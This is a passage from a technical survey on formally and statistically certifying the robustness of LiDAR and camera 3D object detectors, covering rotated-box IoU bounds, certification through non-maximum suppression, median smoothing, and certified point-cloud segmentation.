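Yaw is harder because the footprint becomes a rotated rectangle. Zhou, Fang and colleagues compute the overlap as a polygon whose corners are the points where the two rectangles' edges cross and the corners of each rectangle that lie inside the other. They sort these points by angle and add up the areas of triangles. As the box turns, the polygon's corners move along curves and their number can change, so the overlap no longer changes at a constant rate between a few known breakpoints.

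Checking only the ends of a yaw range can produce a false certificate. Suppose a pedestrian's true and predicted boxes are both 0.6 m square with the same centre, and the predicted yaw can be off by 0° to 90°. The IoU is 1 at both ends of the range but only 0.71 at 45°. A verifier that tested only the ends would wrongly certify an IoU of at least 0.75.

A sound method can divide the yaw range into small steps and bound the overlap at the angles between them. When a rectangle of length L and width W turns about its centre, its overlap with any fixed shape changes by at most (L² + W²)/4 per radian. For a box of 4.5 by 1.8 m, this is 0.10 m² per degree. If the tested angles are 1° apart, subtracting 0.05 m² from each overlap covers every angle in between and lowers the IoU by only about 0.01. At each angle and size, the verifier needs to check only the four extreme positions of the centre, because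 the overlap of two convex shapes can't fall and then rise again as one of them moves in a straight line. The size ranges would also need to be divided into small steps. Nobody appears to have built such a method into a formal verifier for LiDAR detectors, although Huang and colleagues derive an IoU bound for rotated boxes from the ranges that smoothing provides.

Real yaw errors also reduce the overlap. In the car example, where length ranges from 4.3 to 4.7 m and width from 1.7 to 1.9 m, an additional yaw error of up to 5° lowers the minimum footprint IoU from 0.90 to about 0.855.

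Angles also wrap around. A yaw range from 178° to 182° spans only 4°, but software that stores angles from −180° to 180° splits it into two pieces at opposite ends of the scale. The smallest single interval containing both pieces is the full circle, which includes a car perpendicular to the true box. For a box with the right size and centre, this would lower the IoU bound from 0.95 to 0.25. The verifier can avoid this by computing the overlap before the software wraps the angle.

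A rectangle looks the same after half a turn, so yaw angles 180° apart give the same IoU. SECOND uses this symmetry in training by penalizing the sine of the yaw error, and has a separate output to tell the front of a car from the back. An IoU certificate can ignore that output, but then the detector can report an oncoming car as driving away without violating the certificate.

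## Certifying the removal of duplicate boxes

A lower bound on a box's IoU is useful only if that box survives NMS, the last stage of the detector, which removes duplicates. In its usual form, NMS handles each class separately:

1. Discard every box that scores below the reporting threshold.
2. Report the highest-scoring box that remains.
3. Delete every other box whose IoU with the reported box reaches a fixed limit.
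4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no boxes are left.

### How a small change in score alters the output

Suppose one box fits a 4.5 m car exactly and scores 0.801, while a second box of the same size lies 1 m farther away and scores 0.800. Their IoU is 0.64, so with a limit of 0.5, NMS keeps the first and deletes the second. If a perturbation raises the second score by 0.002, NMS keeps the second box instead, and the car's reported position shifts 1 m farther away although neither box has moved.

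A change in ranking can also make NMS remove a different object. For example, two pedestrians might stand with their centres 0.5 m apart, each with a box 0.6 m square, while a third candidate box of 1.1 by 0.6 m spans them both. The wide box has an IoU of 0.55 with each of the others. If the scores are 0.81 for the left pedestrian, 0.80 for the wide box and 0.75 for the right pedestrian, NMS deletes the wide box and reports both people. If the wide box's score rises to 0.82, NMS deletes the other two boxes, and the planner receives one pedestrian instead of two.

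A verifier has only a range for each score. Suppose the box that fits the car exactly scores between 0.70 and 0.90, the box 1 m behind it scores between 0.75 and 0.85, and the reporting threshold is 0.5. Both boxes pass the threshold under every permitted perturbation, so if there are no other candidates, NMS always reports one of them. But because the ranges overlap, the verifier can't prove which one, so it can certify that the car is detected but not that the reported box has an IoU of at least 0.7 with the car.

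In this case the failure is real if the ranges are exact, because when the good box scores 0.70, the bad one scores at least 0.75. With ranges of 0.75 to 0.90 for the good box and 0.70 to 0.85 for the bad one, the failure could come entirely from the method. Both scores depend on mostly the same features, so they may rise and fall together, with the good box always 0.05 ahead. A verifier could detect this by bounding the difference between the two scores directly.

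Some guarantee is available without comparing scores at all. The quantity 1 − IoU obeys the triangle inequality, so if NMS deletes a good box g in favour of a box b, then

IoU(b, G) ≥ IoU(b, g) + IoU(g, G) − 1,

where G is the true box. If g always passes the threshold with the right class and an IoU of at least 0.9, and the NMS limit is 0.5, some reported box has an IoU of at least 0.4. For the 4.5 m car, that still allows the box to start 2.7 m too far away. Raising the NMS limit to 0.7 would raise the guarantee to 0.6, but would also leave more duplicates.

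### Why the comparisons multiply

The LiDAR detector PIXOR, which works on a bird's-eye view of the scan, predicts one box for every cell of an output grid. The version Cheng used has a 200 by 175 grid, which gives 35,000 boxes and about 612 million pairs. Most pairs don't matter, but a verifier can skip a pair only if its bounds show that one of the boxes always scores too low or that the two never overlap enough. When the bounds are loose, the verifier may also be unable to rule out detections from cells on an empty road. Cheng found up to 20 overlapping boxes on a single vehicle. Twenty boxes form 190 pairs and can be ranked in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways.

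Objects that are far apart can be checked separately, since NMS deletes only overlapping boxes. But in a dense group of pedestrians, whether NMS keeps one box can depend on whether it keeps another, which can depend on a third, and so on. IoUCert (Brückner et al.) avoids these interactions by considering only one object.

The number of candidates also affects how long NMS takes. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, explain that common versions take time roughly proportional to the square of the number of input boxes. An attacker can therefore delay the output by creating many phantom boxes, even if the final detections stay correct. A certificate about the boxes doesn't cover this delay, but a proven upper limit on the number of candidates would. Cutting the list at a fixed length also limits the time, but phantom boxes could then push a pedestrian's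 box off the list.

### Proving that a good box survives

Liu and colleagues, in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, found a condition that avoids working out which box wins. Let Z be a set of possible network outputs before NMS, and let t be the required IoU with the true box. A box belongs to the safe set if two conditions hold for every output in Z:

- It has the right class, passes the score threshold and has an IoU of at least t with the true box.
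- Every box of the same class that could delete it, because it scores at least as high and overlaps it enough, also has an IoU of at least t with the true box.

If the safe set contains any box, the final list contains a good one, because NMS either keeps the safe box or deletes it in favour of a reported box that is also good enough. In the car example, the exact box is not safe for t = 0.7 because the competing box's IoU is only 0.64. It is safe for t = 0.6, even though NMS may keep either box.

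This condition requires comparing pairs of boxes, but not checking every ranking. It can fail even when the guarantee holds, for example if one candidate is good under some perturbations and a different candidate is good under the rest. To check the condition, Liu and colleagues write the score and overlap rules as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1. A standard solver took 4.9 seconds per object on average.

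The set Z comes from random sampling, because sound bounds for networks of this size are out of reach. The method runs the detector on 30,000 random perturbations and records how far each output number moves from its original value. It then runs 5,000 more and finds the single factor c by which all these ranges must grow to contain the new outputs. With N samples in this second step, the enlarged ranges contain the outputs for at least a share 1 − α of random perturbations, with confidence 1 − β, if

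N ≥ 2 ln(1/β)/α + 2 + 2 ln(2/α)/α.

For α = 0.01 and β = 0.001, this gives 2,444 samples. The number doesn't depend on how many boxes the network predicts, since the second step estimates only c.

If the solver finds an output in Z that violates the condition, the network may never produce that output. The method uses 2,000 further samples to estimate how far the output is from the real ones, removes a ball of that radius around it from Z, and runs the solver again. Each round weakens the guarantee slightly. With one round and 37,000 samples in all, a certified object keeps an acceptable box for at least 98% of random perturbations, with 98% confidence.

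### Results and the dispute over soundness

Liu and colleagues tested medium and large versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11 on 100 photographs containing 527 objects. Each pixel could change by up to 1/255 or 2/255. They compared the certificates with the results of a larger test using a million random perturbations. For the medium YOLO11 at the smaller limit and t = 0.5, 363 objects were robust in the larger test. The method certified about 345 of these, and about five of the 164 that were not robust. Across all networks and both limits, between 98.6% and 100% of certified objects passed the larger test. The few that failed don't contradict the guarantee, which allows failures on 2% of perturbations.

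The IoU bounds are harder to judge. On average they differed by 0.42 to 0.53 from the lowest IoU that a gradient attack found, compared with 0.47 to 0.62 for a simpler sampling method. Liu and colleagues take the smaller difference as evidence of tighter bounds, but the measure doesn't distinguish bounds above the attack's result from bounds below it. A bound far below the result is loose, while a bound far above it means that the attack lowered the IoU more than random noise did. A difference of about half the IoU scale is large in either case.

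A much simpler test would also give this guarantee. An engineer could run the complete detector, including NMS, on 194 random perturbations and check one object's box each time. If every check passed, the same 98% guarantee would hold with 98% confidence, without output ranges or a solver. The framework's test is stricter because every combination of outputs in Z has to pass, including combinations that never appeared in the samples. This may add some protection, but the theorem doesn't quantify it and gives no guarantee for the worst perturbation.

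Brückner and colleagues write that this framework, a probabilistic verifier for larger detectors, "suffers from unsound robustness certificates, even for small models". The criticism is correct if a certificate must cover every permitted perturbation. Liu and colleagues could reply that they never claim such coverage. They argue that robustness to most sensor noise is acceptable in practice, and that demanding complete robustness often reduces performance significantly. For small networks, they also describe a separate version that uses formal bounds instead of samples.

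However, the pseudocode in their appendix does not match their definition. It compares boxes that certainly have the right class only with boxes whose class is uncertain. Because it never compares two boxes that are both certainly cars, the pseudocode as printed would accept the exact box in the worked example at t = 0.7, even though the rival box can delete it. The program used in the experiments may differ, but anyone who reuses the method should implement the definition.

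The safe-set argument is the most useful part for LiDAR. It is deterministic, so if a verifier could supply sound output ranges for a LiDAR detector, the argument would extend a worst-case proof through NMS, though the solver would need IoU bounds for rotated boxes. The sampling step would work unchanged because it treats the network as a black box, but its guarantee would still be based only on samples.

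### Enclosing boxes instead of deleting them

In 2020, Cheng instead changed the post-processing to preserve a guarantee from training. The guarantee applies only in the critical area near the vehicle, which was 30 by 30 m in the trial. Cheng kept PIXOR's backbone fixed and adjusted only the last layers. Training lets each feature entering the last three layers vary by up to 0.001 and uses interval bounds to track the effect on every output. The loss is zero when the object's score stays above the threshold and each number describing the box stays within a fixed tolerance of its label. If the loss reaches zero for a training scan, the outputs stay within these limits under any change that moves each of those features by at most 0.001.

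The main weakness of this proof is that it starts deep inside the network, after the grid step, so it does not relate the 0.001 perturbation to any movement of LiDAR points. Cheng's trial was also preliminary. With a tolerance of 0.01 on each number, some ordinary PIXOR models had zero loss without further training, which may only mean that 0.001 is a very small perturbation.

The next step enlarges each predicted box by the margins described earlier, so that it contains the car despite the permitted errors. Ordinary NMS can then undo the guarantee, because the proof covers only the box from the grid cell at the car's centre. A neighbouring cell may produce a box with a higher score but no guarantee, and NMS would keep that box and discard the guaranteed one.

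Cheng therefore replaces NMS in the critical area with non-max-inclusion. Like NMS, this method starts with the highest-scoring box and groups it with the boxes that overlap it strongly, but it reports one large box that encloses the whole group. Whatever the ranking, the guaranteed box ends up in some group, and the box reported for that group encloses the guaranteed box and the car inside it. Extra candidates can only make the reported box larger, so proving containment requires only one certified candidate, without comparing scores.

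The disadvantage is that the boxes can be much larger than the objects. In Cheng's trial on the KITTI driving data, enclosing all the candidates could require 60% more width and 30% more length. A car of 4.5 by 1.8 m would get a box of about 5.9 by 2.9 m, which extends 54 cm beyond the car on each side and has an IoU of only 0.48 with it even when centred. Part of the increase arises because the prototype enlarges the width by 10% and the length by 5% at each step until the box encloses every candidate. A better fitting method would produce smaller boxes, but a stray candidate could still stretch a parked car's box into the self-driving vehicle's lane. Non-max-inclusion can also merge two pedestrians into one box.

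Later work moved the enlargement to after NMS and measured the necessary factors on training images. In an example from *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, every pedestrian box becomes 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high. *Unaligned but Safe* adds a worst-case factor that doesn't depend on training data. If a predicted box has an IoU of at least t with the true box, and neither is rotated relative to the other, multiplying its length and width by

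k = (2 − t)/t

always makes it contain the true box. The factor is 1.86 for t = 0.7 and 3 for t = 0.5, so even at the stricter threshold a car-sized prediction grows to 8.4 by 3.3 m. A safety margin in the motion planner can replace part of this. If the planner already keeps 0.5 m clear on each side of a 1.8 m wide box, the factor for the width falls from 1.86 to 1.30.

Both papers deal with camera images and keep ordinary NMS. The theorem assumes that the surviving box has the required IoU, which a safe-set proof could establish. Combining the theorem with such a proof would guarantee containment without merging boxes, but at common IoU thresholds the enlarged boxes would be even bigger than those from non-max-inclusion.

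### Detectors without NMS

Some detectors learn to produce one box per object and need no NMS. DETR, a transformer-based camera detector, matches each object to exactly one prediction during training. *TransFusion* (2022) applies the same idea to LiDAR and camera data and remains highly accurate without NMS, whereas CenterPoint, a more conventional LiDAR detector, loses about 12% in mean average precision without it. Gu and colleagues list YOLOv10 and YOLO26 among recent detectors that also omit NMS.

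Without NMS, a good box that passes the score threshold always reaches the final list, so the second condition of the safe set is no longer needed. But it is harder to prove that the detector reports each object only once, because the proof must show that every duplicate stays below the threshold.

*Learning non-maximum suppression* (2017) explains that a detector can give one high score per object only if it processes neighbouring detections together. DETR and TransFusion do this with attention layers, which let each prediction depend on all the others. These layers multiply pairs of quantities that both vary with the input, so their bounds loosen quickly, and Brückner and colleagues say the layers are still highly challenging for verifiers. The networks in the vision-transformer benchmark that Ladner and colleagues report for the 2026 verification competition have at most 76,000 parameters,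 less than a hundredth as many as the YOLOv3-tiny models that IoUCert verified.

One-to-one training doesn't always remove the duplicates either. *Training Strategies for Vision Transformers for Object Detection* (2023) found several overlapping boxes on single objects even after reducing the number of predictions to 400, and adding NMS clearly improved the results for vehicles. *NMS Strikes Back* (Ouyang-Zhang, Cho and colleagues, 2022) compared the two training methods under the same conditions. Matching several predictions to each object and then applying NMS scored up to 2.5 points higher in mean average precision. Replacing a convolutional detector with a transformer just to keep NMS out of the proof therefore looks like a bad choice at present.

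A braking function could avoid NMS without a new network by using the nearest candidate box in the vehicle's path before any candidates are deleted. If one candidate provably lies in the path and starts at most 0.5 m beyond the rear of the car ahead, the function can't overestimate the distance to that car by more than 0.5 m, regardless of the other candidates. Preventing unnecessary braking would still require bounds on every candidate that might pass the threshold.

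## Smoothing a LiDAR detector

Smoothing runs the detector on many noisy copies of the scan and uses only the final boxes. Because it treats the detector as a black box, it needs no bounds for the grid, the backbone, the box head or NMS.

The base detector still has jumps at cell walls, but the noise averages them out. Suppose a point lies 1 mm from a wall and an attacker moves it 2 mm, across the wall. With noise of 25 cm on every coordinate, the point already lands on each side of the wall in about half of the noisy copies, and the move changes that share by only 0.3 percentage points.

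### Percentiles under noise

Chiang and colleagues developed median smoothing for numerical outputs instead of labels. Let f(x) be one output of the detector, such as the distance to the near end of a car, and let G be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every input coordinate. The percentile hₚ(x) is the value that f(x + G) stays at or below with probability p. The smoothed detector outputs the median, which is hₚ(x) for p = 0.5.

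The proof turns the number into a yes-or-no question. For any limit y, ask whether f(x + G) is at most y. If the answer is "yes" with probability p, the smoothing theorem for classifiers guarantees that after a perturbation of length ε, it is still "yes" with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ). Now let y be the percentile for b = Φ(ε/σ). Before the perturbation, the output stays at or below y with probability b. Afterwards, it does so with probability at least Φ(ε/σ − ε/σ), which is one half, so the new median can't exceed y. The same argument works from below, and together they give

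hₐ(x) ≤ median at x + δ ≤ h_b(x), with a = Φ(−ε/σ) and b = Φ(ε/σ),

for every perturbation δ of length up to ε.

For a perturbation of length σ, a is 16% and b is 84%. If the distance to the car has a median of 20.0 m, a 16th percentile of 19.8 m and an 84th percentile of 20.3 m, no such perturbation can move the reported distance outside 19.8 to 20.3 m. For a perturbation of length 2σ, the limits are the 2nd and 98th percentiles.

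The percentiles are estimated from samples, so the method adds a margin for sampling error. Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, which puts the upper limit at about the 92.5th percentile. With 2,000 noisy copies and their confidence level of 99.999%, the certified limit is roughly the 1,900th smallest value instead of the 1,850th.

### Medians and means

The standard bound for the mean depends on the full range of possible outputs. Suppose the distance output can lie between 0 and 70 m and its mean under noise is 20 m. For a perturbation of length σ, the bound allows the new mean to be anywhere from 4 to 47 m, even if every noisy copy gave a distance within 30 cm of 20 m. The median bound instead uses the observed spread and needs no limits on the output. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024), which smooths forecasts of where people will walk, offers the median for outputs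 without known limits for the same reason.

Taking the mean also produces boxes that the detector did not find in any copy. If it finds a car at 20 m in 60% of the copies and another at 30 m in the rest, the mean distance is 24 m, where there may be nothing. The median distance is 20 m. With three or more different boxes, though, the median length can come from one box and the median width from another.

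A newer bound makes the mean more competitive. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, replace the output range with the variance C of the outputs under noise. If the mean may change by at most t, the certified radius is

R = σ√ln(1 + t²/C).

For outputs with a standard deviation of 20 cm and a tolerance of 50 cm, R is 1.4σ. If those outputs follow a normal distribution, median smoothing certifies 2.5σ, so using the variance alone still gives a smaller radius. Zhang and Frank tighten their bound by also estimating the gradient of the smoothed output. They tested it by predicting the angle of rotated handwritten digits with a tolerance of 10°. Their strongest version, which also uses the output range, certified an average radius of 0.210, compared with 0.120 for an earlier method that trims extreme outputs before averaging.

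Their experiments don't include bounding boxes, so medians are still the better-tested choice for boxes. Their confidence intervals are also exact only in the limit of many samples. In a test on 100 digits, an attack broke two of the certificates, which is within the 5% error rate they allowed.

### Fixed places for a changing list

Chiang and colleagues match boxes across noisy copies by grouping them into bins and sorting each bin. Their best version uses one bin for each combination of a class and a cell in a 3 × 3 grid over the image, sorts the boxes by position, and fills unused places with infinity. Each place holds five numbers, four for the sides of the box and one for its label. The label is certified only if its lower and upper bounds agree.

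Because of the infinities, at the settings above, a box that is missing from its place in more than about 5% of the copies has an infinite upper limit and gets no certificate. This can happen even to an object the detector always finds. For example, if the centre of a car lies on the border between two bins, each bin contains the car in only about half of the copies.

Chiang and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 photographs from the COCO dataset, using the camera detector YOLOv3 and an IoU threshold of 0.5. The original detector had an average precision of 48.7%. The best smoothed version had 32.0%, and its certified average precision was 4.2% for perturbations of length 0.36. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of that length could change one colour value of one pixel by about a third of its range.

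| Version of YOLOv3 | Average precision | Certified average precision |
|---|---|---|
| original | 48.7% | none |
| smoothed, no bins, sorted by score | 17.6% | 1.2% |
| smoothed, bins by class and location, sorted by position | 32.0% | 4.2% |
| the same, without a denoiser | 9.5% | 0.4% |

The denoiser is a separate network that cleans each noisy image before detection. The theorem still applies because f can be any function, including a denoiser followed by a detector. An attack on the smoothed detector lowered its recall by only 1.1%, and Chiang and colleagues conclude that the bound is probably quite loose. But their attack took only 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies, so a stronger attack might have lowered recall further.

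LiDAR detectors also need preparation for noise before smoothing, because smoothing a detector that finds almost nothing under noise would certify the prediction that the road is empty. *Robust Single-Stage Fully Sparse 3D Object Detection via Detachable Latent Diffusion* (2025) adds Gaussian noise to the normalized points of nuScenes scans. HEDNet, a recent detector, has a mean average precision of 66.6 at a noise level of 0.01, 20.4 at 0.10 and 1.0 at 0.15. At the same levels, RSDNet, which learns from several types of noisy samples, scores 68.7, 34.2 and 7.5.

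### A car that turns or moves away

COMMIT, by Huang and colleagues, applies median smoothing to 3D boxes. The AAAI 2025 version tests a LiDAR detector (SECOND), a camera detector (MonoCon) and three detectors that combine both sensors (CLOCs, FocalsConv and MVX-Net). The preprint lacks MVX-Net, but its main results for the other four are identical. COMMIT avoids the matching problem by considering only the car directly ahead and the highest-scoring box for it.

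The perturbation is a physical change in the scene. In one set of tests, the car ahead turns by up to 30° either way. In the other, its distance varies from 10 to 15 m. Both changes are far too large for a single smoothing certificate. Suppose the car has 1,000 returns, each about 2.3 m from its axis of rotation. A 30° turn moves each return by 1.2 m, so the whole perturbation has a Euclidean length of 38 m, about 150 times the noise level of 0.25 m.

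Huang and colleagues therefore split the range of angles into 600 intervals of 0.1°. Within one interval, the same returns move by at most 4 mm each, and the perturbation has a length of 13 cm, about half of σ. The other 99,000 points in a scan are background and don't move, so they add nothing to this length.

A detector with two sensors needs two kinds of noise, since pixel values and metres have different scales. Let σₓ and σₚ be the noise levels for the image and the points, and let Mₓ and Mₚ be the largest changes in each within an interval. Rescaling one input so that both have the same noise level reduces the problem to ordinary median smoothing, with a combined shift of

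s = √(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²).

For each interval, the method runs the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of the scene at one end of the interval and finds the score at percentile Φ(−s). The lowest of the 600 results is a lower bound on the smoothed detector's score at every angle in the range. The percentile is the 31st if only the points change, by 13 cm, and the 26th if the image also changes by 0.4σₓ. In the experiments, the noise levels for the points and the image have the same numerical value, 0.25 for turning and 0.5 for changes in distance.

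### The overlap bound for rotated boxes

The same calculation gives a lower and an upper limit for each of the seven box numbers in each interval. To convert them into a bound on IoU, Huang and colleagues take the smallest permitted length and width and work out where each corner of the footprint could lie as the centre and yaw vary. The convex hull of these regions, meaning the smallest convex shape that contains them all, encloses every permitted footprint of that size. Any part of the predicted footprint outside the true one must also lie in the part of the hull outside the true one. The overlap is therefore at least

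predicted length × predicted width − area of the hull outside the true footprint.

They multiply this by the smallest possible overlap in height. A similar calculation with the largest permitted box gives an upper limit on the union, and dividing the product by that limit gives the bound.

The bound is sound but loose. Suppose the true car measures 4.5 by 1.8 m, and the predicted box has the right size, height and heading, but its centre may be off by up to 20 cm in each horizontal direction. The hull measures 4.9 by 2.2 m, and 2.7 m² of it lies outside the true footprint. This gives an overlap of at least 5.4 m² and an IoU of at least 0.50, although the true minimum IoU is 0.74. The bound is loose because the formula subtracts the overhang on all four sides, while a shifted box sticks out on two sides at most.

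Huang and colleagues report in the preprint that the certified share of turning scenes falls to zero for every detector at an IoU threshold of about 0.6, so no detector has a certified turning scene at 0.7, the usual threshold for cars. The loose bound probably explains much of the drop.

### Results in simulated scenes

The data come from CARLA, a driving simulator. Huang and colleagues trained the detectors on 3,500 frames with added noise and built 62 test scenes for each type of change, with blue, red or black cars and with or without buildings and pedestrians. Every detector found the car in all scenes when nothing changed. The table gives the share of scenes with a certified score of at least 0.8 and the share with a certified IoU above 0.5.

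| Detector | Sensors | Turn up to 20°: score | Turn up to 20°: IoU | Turn up to 30°: score | Turn up to 30°: IoU | 10 to 15 m: score | 10 to 15 m: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MonoCon | camera | 75.8% | 0% | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| CLOCs | both | 50.0% | 69.4% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
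| MVX-Net | both | 100% | 0% | unclear | 0% | 85.5% | 0% |

The paper lists the unclear entry as 99.71%, which must be a mistake. That isn't a whole number of scenes out of 62, and apart from sampling error, the certified share can't exceed the 93.55% of scenes in which the same smoothed detector kept its score in tests.

Only CLOCs has both score and IoU certificates for the same type of change. For turns of up to 30°, it has a certified score in 31 of the 62 scenes and a certified IoU in 33, so between 2 and 31 scenes have both. Huang and colleagues summarize their results for such turns as confident detection in all scenes and an IoU of at least 0.5 in 53.23%. No single detector achieved both results, since the first is from FocalsConv and the second from CLOCs.

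SECOND's zeros for the certified score depend on the threshold of 0.8. At a threshold of 0.5, which the preprint also tests, SECOND has a certified score in every scene for turns of up to 25° and in 62.9% of scenes for turns of up to 30°.

The share of scenes in which SECOND's IoU is certified falls from 100% at 20° to zero at 25°. Huang and colleagues also tested the smoothed detectors at 6,000 angles, spaced 0.01° apart. For turns of up to 25°, SECOND's IoU stayed above 0.5 in 96.8% of scenes. MVX-Net's IoU stayed above 0.5 in every scene at every range of angles, although it received no IoU certificates. Because the perturbation has only one parameter, such a dense test leaves few gaps, so most of the difference between the certified and tested results probably comes from slack in the proof rather than the detectors.

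Another result in the preprint casts doubt on SECOND's 100%. In a comparison of sampling strategies on 15 of the 62 scenes, SECOND has no certified IoU, even for turns of up to 10° and an IoU threshold of 0.3. One of the strategies uses the same 0.1° intervals as the main experiment, so the two figures can't both be right. The AAAI version repeats the 100%, which is the only strong overlap result for a LiDAR-only detector and remains uncertain until someone reruns the experiment.

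Huang and colleagues conclude that combining sensors improves certified robustness. The results for CLOCs, which combines sensors, support this for large turns and for changes in distance. But SECOND, which uses only LiDAR, has a better certified IoU than CLOCs for turns up to 20°, if its figures are correct, and the other two combined detectors have no certified IoU. The way a detector combines its sensors therefore seems to matter more than whether it combines them.

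Smoothing also has mixed effects. For turns of up to 20°, the original CLOCs kept a score of 0.8 in all scenes, while the smoothed version did so in only half. For turns of up to 30°, the original's share fell to 3.2% and the smoothed version's stayed at half. Raising the noise level from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the share of scenes with a certified score for CLOCs at 30° from 50.0% to 79.0%, but reduced the share with a certified IoU for SECOND at 10° from 100% to zero. The table's certificates for turning and for changes in distance belong to models with different noise levels, so a vehicle that ran one of these models would have only one of the two sets of certificates.

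### From the simulator to the road

The 62 scenes come from only 15 places in one simulated town. The 15 m limit is also very short for driving, and Huang and colleagues chose it because all the detectors' performance dropped sharply by that distance. Extending the method to several objects is probably harder than they imply. They call it straightforward with the box alignment of Chiang and colleagues, but on COCO the choice of bins and sorting alone changed the certified precision by a factor of more than three. No successor to COMMIT for LiDAR seems to have appeared, and *LipSSD* describes certified defences for object detection in general as "still at an early stage".

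COMMIT needs the scene at all 600 angles. A simulator can supply these, but a vehicle on the road has only the scan it has just recorded. The certificates therefore apply only to the scenes tested before deployment.

The theorem also treats the scan as a fixed list of points that move with the car, but the laser beams stay fixed while the car turns. When the edge of the car moves out of a beam's path, the return jumps to whatever is behind the car, perhaps a wall 10 m farther away. That changes the scan by 10 m in Euclidean length. With 1,000 noisy copies per interval and the 95% overall confidence that Huang and colleagues chose, the method can cover a change of at most about 2.35σ, or 59 cm at σ = 0.25 m. A single 10 m jump would rule out a certificate for its interval, and such jumps probably occur in many of the 600 intervals.

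Jumps may also violate the proof's assumption that no two scenes within an interval differ by more than the scenes at its ends. This is easy to prove for a fixed list of points, because each point moves steadily farther from its starting position as the car turns. But it can fail if a beam misses the car for only part of an interval. Huang and colleagues say that the assumption is hard to prove and check it by experiment. Their experiments cover only camera images and, for turning, only intervals of up to 0.06°, while the certificates use intervals of 0.1°.

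The stated 95% confidence may be too high for the IoU certificates. The preprint's pseudocode divides the permitted error among the intervals but not among the 14 limits for each box, two for each of its seven numbers. If the program does the same, the guaranteed confidence is only 30%, although the actual error rate is probably far below the 70% this allows. Correcting this would loosen the bounds only slightly.

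The guarantee holds for the exact median, but a vehicle can only estimate this median from noisy copies of each frame. With 100 copies, the sample median lies between the true 40th and 60th percentiles about 95% of the time, so the certificate would need an extra margin for this error. The noise may also be too strong for small objects. Noise of 25 cm on every coordinate slightly blurs the outline of a car, but it spreads the 30 returns from a 60 cm wide pedestrian over about twice that width.

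## Certified labels for the points of a single object

Detectors are hard to smooth largely because they output a list of boxes whose length can change. A segmentation network always returns one label per input point, so labels from different noisy copies of the input match up automatically. Even so, the published segmentation certificates for point clouds seem to cover only the parts of single objects from ShapeNet, a collection of computer-drawn models.

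The task has 16 object categories and 50 part labels, about three per category. Fischer and colleagues say the network receives the object's category along with its points. For an airplane, it only has to choose between parts such as the wings and the tail. In a street scan, the network has to work out which points belong to a car.

### Objects that turn, shear or twist

Lorenz and colleagues applied their verifier, 3DCertify, to a segmentation version of PointNet with 64 points per object. For rotations of up to 10° either way about the vertical axis, it certified 95.7% of the points that the network labelled correctly. Using plain intervals around the rotated points instead certified only 32.2%. With 1,024 points per object, 3DCertify certified 95.5% for rotations of up to 5°.

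The result for 1,024 points is surprisingly good, since the same verifier certified only 37.1% of correctly classified objects with that many points for rotations of up to 3°. The verifier split the range of angles into 5° pieces for segmentation but handled a 6° range at once for classification, which probably explains only part of the difference. The network's design may explain more, because a segmentation PointNet labels each point using both its own features and features max-pooled over the whole object, and the max pooling loosens only the bounds on the pooled features.

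Even when most points have certificates, few objects may have certificates for all their points. If each of an object's 64 points independently had a 95.7% chance of a certificate, 6% of objects would be fully certified. Uncertified points probably cluster where two parts of an object meet, so the true share is likely to be higher.

TPC, the smoothing method of Chu and colleagues, does the same task by taking a separate vote for each point. The table gives the share of all points whose labels are both correct and certified, again with 64 points per object. Chu and colleagues converted the 3DCertify figures to this measure.

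| Change covered | TPC | 3DCertify |
|---|---|---|
| rotation of up to 5° about the vertical axis | 87.8% | 85.7% |
| rotation of up to 10° | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| any rotation about the vertical axis | 70.8% | not tested |
| shear of up to 0.2 (sideways shift per unit of height) | 86.1% | not tested |
| twist of up to 180° per unit of height | 74.5% | not tested |

The two methods are almost equal for small rotations, but 3DCertify's guarantee is deterministic and applies to the original network. TPC's main benefit is that it covers every rotation about the vertical axis.

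Each of TPC's certificates holds with 99.9% confidence, but the description of the segmentation test includes no correction for testing many points at once. Without such a correction, the confidence that all 64 certificates of an object are valid could be as low as 93.6%. For a scan of 100,000 points, the same error rate would allow 100 false certificates on average.

### How SegCertify works

Fischer and colleagues designed SegCertify to control this error while certifying labels against small movements of every point. They first explain why two simpler methods fail.

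A majority vote that treats each complete labelling of an object as a single class can fail even when the individual labels are stable. If each of 2,048 points independently kept its usual label in 99.9% of noisy copies, the usual complete labelling would appear in only 13% of them, so no labelling would have a majority. Another option is to certify every point separately and report the smallest radius, but a single point on the seam between two parts can then reduce the radius for the whole object to zero.

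SegCertify lets the model abstain, meaning that it gives no label to a point whose label is too unstable. The user chooses a threshold τ of at least one half, and the model labels a point only if one label appears with a probability above τ under noise. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the network on a first batch of noisy copies and note the most frequent label for each point.
2. Run it on a second, separate batch of n copies and count how often each point receives the label from step 1.
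3. For each point, compute a p-value, which is the probability of a count at least this high if the label's true probability were only τ.
4. Keep the labels whose p-values pass a test corrected for the number of points, and abstain on the rest.

The separate batch in step 2 prevents a bias that would arise from choosing a label and testing it on the same samples.

Suppose τ is 0.75 and a point receives the same label in 800 of 1,000 copies. Its p-value is about 0.0001, low enough to pass a single test at an error rate of 0.001. But with 2,048 points, a few unstable ones could pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.0000005, and the point needs at least 816 matching copies.

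SegCertify normally uses the Holm correction, which is slightly less strict. It sorts the N p-values and compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Both corrections keep the probability of even one false certificate below α, and neither assumes that the points are independent. In the ShapeNet experiments, Holm raised certified accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

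The certified radius is the same for every labelled point:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ).

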